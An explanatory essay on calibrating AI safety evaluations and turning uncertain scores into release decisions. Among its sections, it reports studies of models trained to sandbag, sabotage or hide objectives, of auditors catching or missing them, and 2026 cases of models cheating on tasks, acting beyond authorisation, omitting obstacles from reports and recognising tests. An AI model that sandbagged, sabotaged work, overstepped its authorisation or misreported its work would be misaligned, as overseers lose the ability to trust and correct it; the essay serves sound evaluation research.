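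An evaluator can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but it falls behind newer models. On version 4.3 of the index, the leading models scored 53 and GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-strongest open-weight model, scored 42. A reference model much weaker than the model under test can fail to reveal a change that affects only strong models, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's revision. Developers have an advantage because they can keep the weights of their own retired models.

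The evaluator will eventually need a newer reference model, and it should run the old and new models together for a while before dropping the old one. Each replacement adds error to comparisons of scores over time. If each replacement adds an independent error with a standard error of 1 point, nine replacements produce a standard error of 3 points. After several years, small changes over the full period may be impossible to distinguish from this accumulated error.

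Keeping the test itself fixed has a drawback too, because the leading models eventually saturate it. Artificial Analysis held back updates to keep its index stable while companies launched major models, then decided that the old version was becoming less useful. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks, released a month earlier, as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

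Frequent checks can also expose private tasks, because each run at an outside host sends the questions to another company. METR uses hosts for open models only if they agree to retain none of its data. METR's results show how hard it is to tell whether a leak has occurred. Leaving out the 15 per cent of its tasks that are public changes most models' time horizons by 5 to 10 per cent, but cuts Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR suspects instead that the model is good at the kind of optimization problem that a few of the public tasks contain.

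An evaluator can limit the exposure of its private questions by monitoring the hosted model with harmless prompts and using the private questions only on its own machines. Tracking word probabilities can be done with harmless prompts, but only some hosts reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It searches for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model visibly alters how often each appears. The researchers report that it detects subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives, and they tried it on 131 hosted services. A method this sensitive will also detect changes that don't affect safety, so after an alarm the evaluator still has to run the safety evaluation itself to find out whether the score has changed.

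## Calibrating against known models and between laboratories

Weekly runs on a reference model can show whether an evaluation's results have changed since last year, but not whether last year's results were accurate. To check accuracy, an evaluator needs a model whose relevant properties are already known. A developer can train a model to flatter its users or sabotage code, then test whether the evaluation detects the behavior. But nobody can supply a model known to enable a given share of novices to make a pathogen.

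Calibration of this kind doesn't need a natural unit, such as the parts per million used for a gas detector's error, because an evaluation's error can be stated as error rates. For example, calibration might show that an evaluation flags 19 out of 20 models that sabotage at least one task in ten, and wrongly flags one in 20 clean models.

### How a blind test works

The developer prepares a set of reference models, some with the property being tested for, at various strengths, and some without it. The models without it should also get extra training on harmless material, because evaluators might otherwise learn to spot any altered model. Someone not involved in the testing assigns the models random labels and keeps the key. The evaluators test each model and record a verdict before they see the key.

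Suppose a developer prepares 100 different models and gets these invented results:

| Share of tasks the models sabotage | Models tested | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 4 |
| 2% | 20 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 17 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |

The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and the detection rate rises from 20 to 100 per cent as the sabotage becomes more frequent. Chemists commonly define a method's detection limit as the weakest level it detects 95 per cent of the time, with the alarm set so that only 5 per cent of blank samples trigger it. By that definition, the limit here is a sabotage frequency between 5 and 10 per cent.

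Even the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because an evaluation that catches only 86 per cent of such models would still flag all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the evaluation catches at least 95 per cent of them, the developer would need to test it on 59 different models and have it flag every one. Repeated tests of one model show only how consistently the evaluation treats that model.

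Making models of graded strength need not be expensive. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, average the weights of an altered model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered

The blend is the original model at q = 0 and the fully altered model at q = 1. Blending is meant to keep the altered model as normal as possible in other respects, but a series of blends could also serve as a set of reference strengths. The developer would have to measure how often each blend misbehaves, because halving q may not halve the rate.

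### What auditors have found

The published studies mostly measure detection at one strength, and many omit the false-alarm rate. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams examined a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, a result compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. The exercise also included no decoy models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often the teams would have wrongly reported one.

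Automated auditors make larger studies possible. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench, which is larger still, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, which it does not disclose when asked directly. One has a hidden preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. An automated investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

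With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful added tool had another language model write many varied passages for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the target's internal activity raised the success rate with some models and lowered it with others.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified the models that cared strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but those that deferred too much to users in only 17 of 64. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over 14 behaviours has a standard error of 8 percentage points as an estimate for behaviours in general. Running each test 16 times, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, does not reduce this error.

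AuditBench's main results do not include a false-alarm rate either. Every model tested has a planted behavior, and an investigator required to make ten guesses about a clean model would make ten false accusations. The existing records could be used to estimate a rough substitute. If the guesses about a model that invents citations often include flattery, a behavior planted only in other models, the investigator probably guesses flattery regardless of which model it is investigating.

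In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. The automated part of the audit produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who has the same role in the company's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every one correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each of the other two.

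Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But with so few models, it is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05) and a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The sabotaging models were also easy to detect, since nobody had trained them to hide the sabotage.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only the most blatant of the three. Some transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent. The agent scored nearly all of these correctly, but they were too rare to stand out in the average scores or the summary report. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An evaluator looking for rare misbehaviour should therefore examine the worst cases as well as the average.

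The clean models made the task harder because they misbehaved more, in a general and erratic way, than the Claude models Anthropic had released. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5 instead, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three. A detection limit therefore depends on both the evaluation and the clean models, just as a chemist needs a stronger signal when the blanks are contaminated.

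### Locked capabilities

Reference models can also test elicitation. A model with a locked capability performs badly unless the prompt contains a password, so its makers know its true ability and the evaluators do not. Suppose such a model scores 30 per cent locked and 70 per cent unlocked, and an elicitation team without the password gets it to 62 per cent. The team has recovered

(62 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.8

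or 80 per cent of the hidden ability. The developer in the biological example could report this figure beside its model's 52 per cent. It could not use it to correct the 52, because nobody knows how much ability, if any, that model is holding back.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024), an early study of the method, found that further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted field. Training was somewhat less reliable when evaluators had no demonstrations and could only judge the model's answers.

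Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. (Sandbagging is hiding one's true ability.) A red team at AISI prepared two models that underperformed and three normal ones, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without retraining them, then another 80 in which they could. The table gives the auditors' estimate of the probability that each model was underperforming:

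| Model | True condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

Before retraining, the auditors caught Oak, one of the two underperforming models, but wrongly flagged all three normal ones. One of those three, Yew, was a copy of a small model the auditors already had as a trusted comparison, altered only to look larger. They also named Cedar, the other underperforming model, as the only one fit for release. After retraining, they caught Cedar and cleared Maple but missed Oak, so they judged two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues say that detection rates cannot be estimated from so few models and a single team.

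The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges or Yew on anything. Later analysis suggests that this training would have led them to the right verdict on both models. Taylor and colleagues accept that this evidence is weaker because everyone knew the answers by then.

Training on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, which matters more for release decisions than the poor verdicts. The training sometimes improved normal models too, so a rise in score is weak evidence that a model was hiding ability. But a capability gate depends on the score a model can reach, whether or not it was hiding anything, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to obtain that score.

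Demonstrations from other tests did not restore the hidden performance, which appears to conflict with the 2024 result. The two studies used models that were locked in different ways, so an elicitation method's success seems to depend partly on how the reference model was built.

### Planted and natural properties

That dependence is the main objection to the approach. A planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, and in either case the detection rate would not apply to a real model.

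There is good evidence that crudely planting a behaviour in a model leaves traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 altered models with that of the originals on the first few words of unrelated text. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the trace but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

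Some traces are visible without access to a model's internals. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts by training models on invented documents, and found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted fact. The documents had presented the fact as surprising. There would be no reason to expect the same question to reveal a false belief that a model picked up in ordinary training.

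Other evidence suggests that planted properties can be harder to find. The red team in the sandbagging study trained its models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about underperforming in writing, where an auditor might have read it. Careless planting can also damage a model in ways that obscure the property. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 released models, each with a hidden decision rule, that had scored only 86 per cent as well as the original model in general conversation. They then planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The more this improved a model's general abilities, the better one technique for reading internal activity recovered its hidden rule.

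The error can go in either direction, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by assuming that real models are somewhat harder to catch and subtracting a few points from the detection rate.

### The test used in laboratory medicine

Hospital laboratories have the same problem. They check their analysers with reference samples, often blood serum that a manufacturer has pooled, frozen or enriched with the substance being measured. This processing can change how the serum reacts in one analyser but not in another. Two analysers may then give the same results for every patient but different results for the reference sample. If a hospital adjusted one of them to match the reference, it would make its patients' results worse. A reference sample is commutable if it behaves like patients' samples in all the methods it is meant to check.

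To test whether a reference sample is commutable for two methods, a laboratory measures samples from a few dozen patients by both methods, plots one set of results against the other and fits a line. It then measures the reference sample by both methods. The reference sample is commutable for those methods if its result lies within the normal scatter around the line.

Evaluators could do the same with two tests of flattery, A and B. Suppose that across 30 ordinary models the scores follow

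B = 0.8A + 2

with a standard deviation of 3 points around the line. A model that scores 40 on A should score about 34 on B, and nearly always between 28 and 40. If a model with planted flattery scores 40 on A and 55 on B, it does not behave like the ordinary models, and evaluators should not use it to calibrate either test against the other.

In detection studies, the equivalent of a patient is a model with a fault that arose without being planted and was later confirmed. Candidates include released OpenAI models that pretended to search the web while using the browser as a calculator, and several models that cheated on METR's tasks. OpenAI and METR have measured how often these faults occurred. An auditor who did not know about them could look for them alongside planted faults of similar frequency. But the sample would be biased towards faults that are easy to find, because it could not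 include any that every existing method has missed.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did part of such a test in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained each of 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a common reference. They then tried four techniques for reading the habit from the models' internal activity.

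How easily the techniques found a habit still varied greatly with the training method. Habits were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues had built them into a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder to find when the model had learned them from another model's answers.

If equally strong versions of one habit differ this much, they cannot all represent a natural one. The study had no natural cases, so it cannot show which version is closest to one. The models were also tiny by current standards, and auditors who rely on conversation might see less variation. But AuditBench reports a similar pattern in a much larger model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

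Until someone makes the comparison with natural faults, evaluators can at least build each reference property in several ways and report the lowest detection rate alongside the average. A developer that cited only the 51.3 per cent would be relying on results from the models easiest to detect.

### When two laboratories disagree

Two laboratories can learn something from a model even if nobody knows its true condition, by testing it separately and comparing results. Both need the same version of the model and the same written protocol, and neither should see the other's result before reporting its own. Each reports a score x and an expanded uncertainty U, which is half the width of its 95 per cent interval, or about two standard errors. Metrologists then calculate

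E_n = (x_lab − x_ref)/√(U_lab² + U_ref²)

where x_ref is the reference laboratory's result. The denominator is the expanded uncertainty of the difference between two independent results. If both laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly, E_n will lie outside the range from −1 to 1 only about 5 per cent of the time, so an absolute value above 1 calls for an investigation.

Suppose one laboratory finds that a model complies with 12 per cent of harmful requests, give or take 4 points, and the reference laboratory finds 19 per cent, also give or take 4. Then

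E_n = (12 − 19)/√(4² + 4²) = −7/5.66 = −1.24

The absolute value is 1.24, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The two intervals, 8–16 and 15–23, overlap, so someone comparing them by eye might well have missed the problem.

E_n is reliable only if the reported uncertainties are correct. If the laboratories had mistakenly reported standard errors of 4 points instead of U, the correct values of U would be 8 and E_n would be −0.62. A laboratory can also pass by reporting a large uncertainty. If the first one had reported 12 ± 10, E_n would be −0.65, so the organisers of a comparison need to set a maximum uncertainty in advance.

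The opposite error occurs when both laboratories use the same test items. Luck in the choice of items then affects both results equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them. If the choice of items accounts for three-quarters of the variance in each result, removing that share cuts each U from 4 to 2, and E_n becomes −7/√(2² + 2²), or about −2.5. A laboratory should therefore report the uncertainty from its choice of items separately from the rest.

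Safety evaluation has no recognised reference laboratory, so the reference value may have to be the average of everyone's results. Suppose three laboratories report 12, 19 and 18 per cent, each ± 4. The average is 16.3 with an expanded uncertainty of 4/√3, or 2.3. But the first laboratory's own result is part of that average, so the two are correlated and the formula needs a minus sign:

E_n = (12 − 16.3)/√(4² − 2.3²) = −1.3

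With the usual plus sign it would be −0.94, and the laboratory would wrongly pass. Averaging also does not protect against a mistake that all the laboratories share, such as using the same faulty grader.

The laboratories can start an investigation by exchanging transcripts. If the reference laboratory's grader finds 18 per cent compliance in the first laboratory's transcripts, grading explains 6 points of the 7-point difference. If it finds 12 per cent, the difference comes from how the laboratories ran the model. In a test of dangerous capability, the laboratory with the higher score may have been better at elicitation. A developer should then use the higher figure unless an error explains it, because averaging would count one team's failure to elicit a capability as evidence that the model lacks it.

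### Three levels of replication

People use "replication" for several kinds of checking, which catch different mistakes:

| What the second team does | What it takes from the first team | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the analysis from logs | The model's recorded answers | Errors in grading and statistics, and overlooked cheating |
| Re-runs the test | Tasks and protocol | Chance variation, server faults and undisclosed settings |
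| Builds a second test | Only the construct | Faulty or leaked tasks, and effects of the test's design |

Repeating the analysis takes little work and can change a result substantially, as METR's correction to its curve fitting did. But it can't show what would have happened on another day or another server. Re-running the evaluation can, though any faults in the tasks remain. If half of a benchmark's tasks had wrong answer keys, for example, two laboratories could get the same score and it would still be meaningless.

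Only a second test can reveal such a fault, but disagreement between two tests is the hardest kind to interpret because they may measure different things. E_n does not apply, because a score of 50 per cent may not mean the same thing on both tests. Evaluators can instead check whether the two tests rank models in the same order, or whether both correctly separate a set of reference models.

Even repeating an analysis requires better records than many evaluators keep. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) checked four sets of records from AI agents for 12 items needed to reconstruct what happened. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 out of 1. None of the sets contained enough information to replay an agent's decision under changed conditions, such as different permissions. The sample is too small to support conclusions about the whole field.

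### What laboratories have compared so far

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for traits such as resistance to jailbreaks and a tendency to make up facts. Tests designed by another company might reveal problems that a model's maker had overlooked. Neither company set out to reproduce the other's results with the other's protocol, so the exercise was not a re-run. Where both companies had tested for the same kind of behaviour, the exercise was closer to a second test of the same construct, though nobody had designed the two tests to match.

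The international network of government AI institutes has come closer to re-running tests. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make up facts. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. In a later exercise, the institutes divided a range of languages among themselves. Dividing the languages extends a test to new conditions but does not replicate it, because a difference between two results could come from the language or from the institute.

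Shared protocols make replication possible but are not replications themselves. The best-practice guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026 builds on NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. Under this guidance, evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but may adapt prompts to each model to measure the most it can do. A comparison between laboratories would have to rule out such adaptation, because a difference in prompts could otherwise be mistaken for measurement error.

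Under the guidance, evaluators should also keep full logs of the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, host, settings and exact code version. A second team with these could repeat the analysis and, if it also had the tasks, re-run the test. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators must still decide how large a disagreement has to be before they investigate. It also does not cover agent tests, which matter for many release decisions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

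Secrecy limits how far such calibration can go. In the same collection of work, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as chemical and biological datasets. That exception would cover the 200 questions in the biological test, and an outside laboratory could not re-run the test without them. It could still write its own questions from the same threat model, or take part in a blind study in which it supplies the reference models, keeps the key identifying them, and has the developer run the evaluation.

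## Turning an uncertain score into a release decision

Reference models and comparisons between laboratories help a developer estimate the error in its scores, but it still has to decide whether to release a model when the score is uncertain. Suppose it builds a harder version of the biological test, with 400 tasks. In each task, the model writes a full plan for rescuing a failed experiment, and a grader judges whether a novice could follow it. The developer's biologists set the danger threshold at 20 per cent usable plans, and the new model scores 16 per cent.

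### Combining the errors

With 400 independent tasks and a score near 20 per cent, the standard error from sampling is 2 points. Suppose that uncertainty about the grader's error rates contributes 1 point, and that differences between equally good harnesses contribute 2. Metrologists combine independent errors with the formula

u = √(Σ c_i² u_i²)

where u_i is the uncertainty from source i, and c_i is how far the final score moves when that source moves by one unit. The squares are there because the variances of independent errors add. All three errors here are already in points of the final score, so each c is 1 and the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3 points.

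The c_i matter when an error arises in some other quantity. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and the corrected rate is 16 per cent. An error of 1 percentage point in specificity then changes the corrected rate by 0.97 points, while the same error in sensitivity changes it by 0.18 points.

Squaring also makes the largest errors dominate. A perfect grader would cut the total only from 3 points to 2.8, while four times as many tasks would cut it to 2.4. If two errors tend to go in the same direction, the formula understates the total. For example, a harness that produces longer plans might also make the grader more lenient. If those two errors always moved together, their combined error would be 3 points, raising the total to 3.6.

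Weak elicitation does not belong in this sum because failing to bring out an ability always makes the score too low, while the other three errors can push it either way. Repeating the test with the same methods repeats the shortfall, so the developer needs a separate upper bound on it, which could come from experience. If outsiders with better tools later raised the scores of the developer's earlier models by up to 6 points, it could assume that they might do so again, though the gain could be larger this time.

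### The guard band

Conformity assessment is the branch of metrology that deals with such decisions, for example whether a water sample contains too much mercury. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM document reproduced by OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology. It separates the limit on the true value, here 20 per cent, from the limit on the measured value, which can be stricter. The gap between the two is the guard band.

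Without a guard band, the developer releases any model that scores below 20. A model whose true rate is exactly 20 per cent then passes half the time, because its score is as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. To let that model pass only 5 per cent of the time, the developer has to lower the limit by 1.645 standard deviations:

20 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 15.1

The new model's score of 16 would pass without the guard band and fail with it. The table gives the chance of passing for models with different true rates, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution.

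| True rate (%) | Passes without guard band (%) | Passes with guard band (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99 | 95 |
| 14 | 98 | 64 |
| 16 | 91 | 38 |
| 18 | 75 | 16 |
| 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 22 | 25 | 1 |

A guard band also holds back more safe models near the threshold. A model with a true rate of 16 per cent is safe by the biologists' definition, but the guard band raises its chance of being held back from 9 to 62 per cent. OIML describes the same trade-off in a factory where 10 out of every 100 resistors are out of tolerance. When the factory inspects them with a small guard band, it accepts 84, of which only one is bad, and rejects 16, of which 7 are good.

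Moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a more precise measurement reduces both. If the developer halved all three errors, the combined uncertainty would be 1.5 points and the limit would rise to 17.5, so a score of 16 on a repeat measurement would pass. The guide mentions measuring again as an alternative to accepting or rejecting, and that seems the sensible choice for a score of 16.

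The developer subtracts the full 6-point bound on the shortfall from weak elicitation, which lowers the limit from 15.1 to 9.1. If the developer instead treated the possible shortfall as an ordinary uncertainty of 3 points, the combined uncertainty would be √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, and the limit would be 13.0. With that limit and an actual shortfall of 6 points, a model at the danger threshold would score 14 on average and pass 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5.

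The guide also assumes that the property being measured has an essentially unique true value. A model's ability depends on who is using it, so the ability behind the "20 per cent" figure has a single true value only after the developer has specified the attacker's skill, tools and budget.

### How wide the margin should be

The 5 per cent is a choice, and it should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Let P be the chance that the model is dangerous, given its score. Releasing it costs P × D on average, where D is the harm from releasing a dangerous model. Holding it back costs (1 − P) × H, where H is the loss from withholding a safe one. Release is the better choice only if

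P < H/(H + D)

If D is 19 times H, the developer should accept a chance of up to 5 per cent. If it has only the score to rely on, the limit is again 15.1. The limit falls to 13.0 if D is 99 times H, and to 10.7 if D is 999 times H. The last figure is unreliable because it depends on how often very large errors occur, which few evaluators know. A rule with no guard band implies that D and H are equal.

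In traffic policing, by contrast, ticketing an innocent driver is a worse error than missing a speeding one. OIML calculates that if a radar's uncertainty is 2 per cent, police who want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. A developer that releases a model unless the evidence clearly proves it dangerous follows the same rule. At 95 per cent confidence, it would accept scores up to 24.9 on the biological test, and a model at the danger threshold would pass 95 per cent of the time.

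The meaning of a score also depends on what the developer knew before the test. Suppose the developer expects a true rate of about 10 per cent, give or take 4, based on its experience with similar models. A score of 15.1 then leaves only a 0.2 per cent chance that the true rate is above 20. If the model is much larger than its predecessors and the developer expects 25 per cent, give or take 4, the same score leaves a 29 per cent chance. A rule that lets a model at the threshold pass only 5 per cent of the time therefore doesn't guarantee that 95 per cent of passing models are safe.

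*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a general rule that an organisation acts only when its confidence that the evidence supports the action exceeds a threshold. The organisation must set the threshold in advance, based on what is at stake and how much the consequences of wrongly acting and wrongly holding back differ. The paper doesn't specify a value, and neither does JCGM, which calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision.

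To leave a margin for progress between tests, Google sets an alert threshold below the level of cyber capability it considers critical. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold in March 2025. Google said a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

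### Trying again until it passes

A model at the danger threshold has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test with the guard band. If the developer makes five independent attempts and counts any pass, the chance rises to

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

With ten attempts, the chance is 40 per cent. A team can cause this unintentionally, for example by testing five checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and picking the one with the best safety results. If all five have a true rate of 20 per cent, the lowest measured rate will average about 16.5 per cent. Repeated runs on the same tasks share some of their errors, so they raise the chance less than independent attempts would. But they also give the team more opportunity to tune the model or the prompts to those tasks.

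Choosing an analysis after seeing the results gives a developer extra chances to pass, as repeating the test would. METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways and got time horizons from 11 to over 270 hours, so a developer that saw all three before choosing one could have met almost any limit.

Preregistration prevents much of this. Before testing, the developer writes down which version it will test and with which tasks, budget and grader, how it will score refusals and cheating, what the limit is, and how many attempts it allows. It should deposit the plan with someone who can confirm the date. The plan can include a second, larger test for scores near the limit if the developer sets the rule for it beforehand.

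The developer also has to count every checkpoint it tested, including those it abandoned. If it plans five attempts and wants to keep the overall chance of wrongly passing at 5 per cent, each attempt can have only a 1 per cent chance, which lowers the limit from 15.1 to 13.0. If the five attempts are runs of one unchanged model, averaging them is better than picking one.

A developer should be allowed to retrain a model that fails an evaluation, because retraining may really make it safer. But the retrained model needs to be tested on new tasks, since the developer has seen which behaviour failed the old ones. The report should also include the number of earlier versions that failed. A reader who sees only the final version's score of 14 per cent cannot tell whether the developer passed on the first attempt or the tenth.

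Requiring a model to pass several reviews has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before public release. If a dangerous model had a 5 per cent chance of passing each of two independent reviews, it would pass both once in 400 times. Reviews that rely on the same tests and graders share their mistakes, so they give less protection than this figure suggests.

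### Pressure on the measure

Once a score decides releases, everyone who wants a release has a reason to lower it, and the score can fall while the danger stays the same. Suppose a team tries many small changes to its safety training. Their effects on the true rate have a standard deviation of 2 points (σ_θ). Their effects on things that only the test responds to, such as a writing style the grader marks down, also have a standard deviation of 2 (σ_b). The random error in each measured change is 3 points (σ_e). If the changes make no difference on average and everything is independent and normal, the expected real share of a measured improvement is

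σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_e²) = 4/17 ≈ 0.24

A change that lowers the score by 6 points then lowers the true rate by about 1.4 points. Adding tasks would reduce the random error σ_e but not σ_b, and even with no random error, only half of the measured improvement would be real.

The usual defence is to keep the gate's tasks away from the people who train the model and use other tasks for everyday development. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the teams that develop models and those that assess them. Separation protects the tasks better than it protects the decision, because the assessment team still works for a company that wants to sell the model. Replacing the gate's tasks from time to time also helps, but evaluators then have to link the old scale to the new one.

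### The release decisions of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber security, the higher of the two cyber thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Neither condition contains a number, and "many" is not defined. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

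"Cannot rule out" works like a guard band, because the developer acts before it is sure that the model has crossed the threshold. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

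The benchmark scores supported the decision but were not enough to determine it, because ExploitBench was saturated and no published rule defines what result on the 20 flaws would count as Critical. The experts' findings match the wording of the threshold much more closely, though somebody still had to judge that a browser and an operating system were enough to represent "many" systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though it had reached the Critical threshold, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at this level, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that they call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. By late October OpenAI had also released Terra, a cheaper model at the same level, and suggested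 using it to process invoices. When even the cheaper models reach the capability threshold, it no longer distinguishes one release from another, so the decision depends on the tests of safeguards and behaviour.

OpenAI presented much of that evidence as comparisons with the previous model. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra did worse on one comparison, because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal incriminating plans, but OpenAI still released it.

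This sort of comparison can show whether a model has improved, but not whether it is safe enough. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests, compared with 41 per cent for Sol, a nearly fivefold reduction. If an attacker could do more than five times as much damage with an answer from Astra than with one from Sol, the expected harm would still rise, other things being equal. Refusals are only one of several safeguards, so these figures are not enough to determine whether expected harm rose.

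Comparisons also featured in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised action. Scores clearly mattered, but OpenAI has not published the bar, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a fixed threshold or made a judgement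 after looking at several scores.

The next release makes OpenAI's threshold for release harder to infer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the company scrapped 6.1. According to the system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting had been one of the two grounds for holding back 6.1, so the shortfall may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have weighed it differently. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes similar scores weaker evidence that its behaviour hasn't changed.

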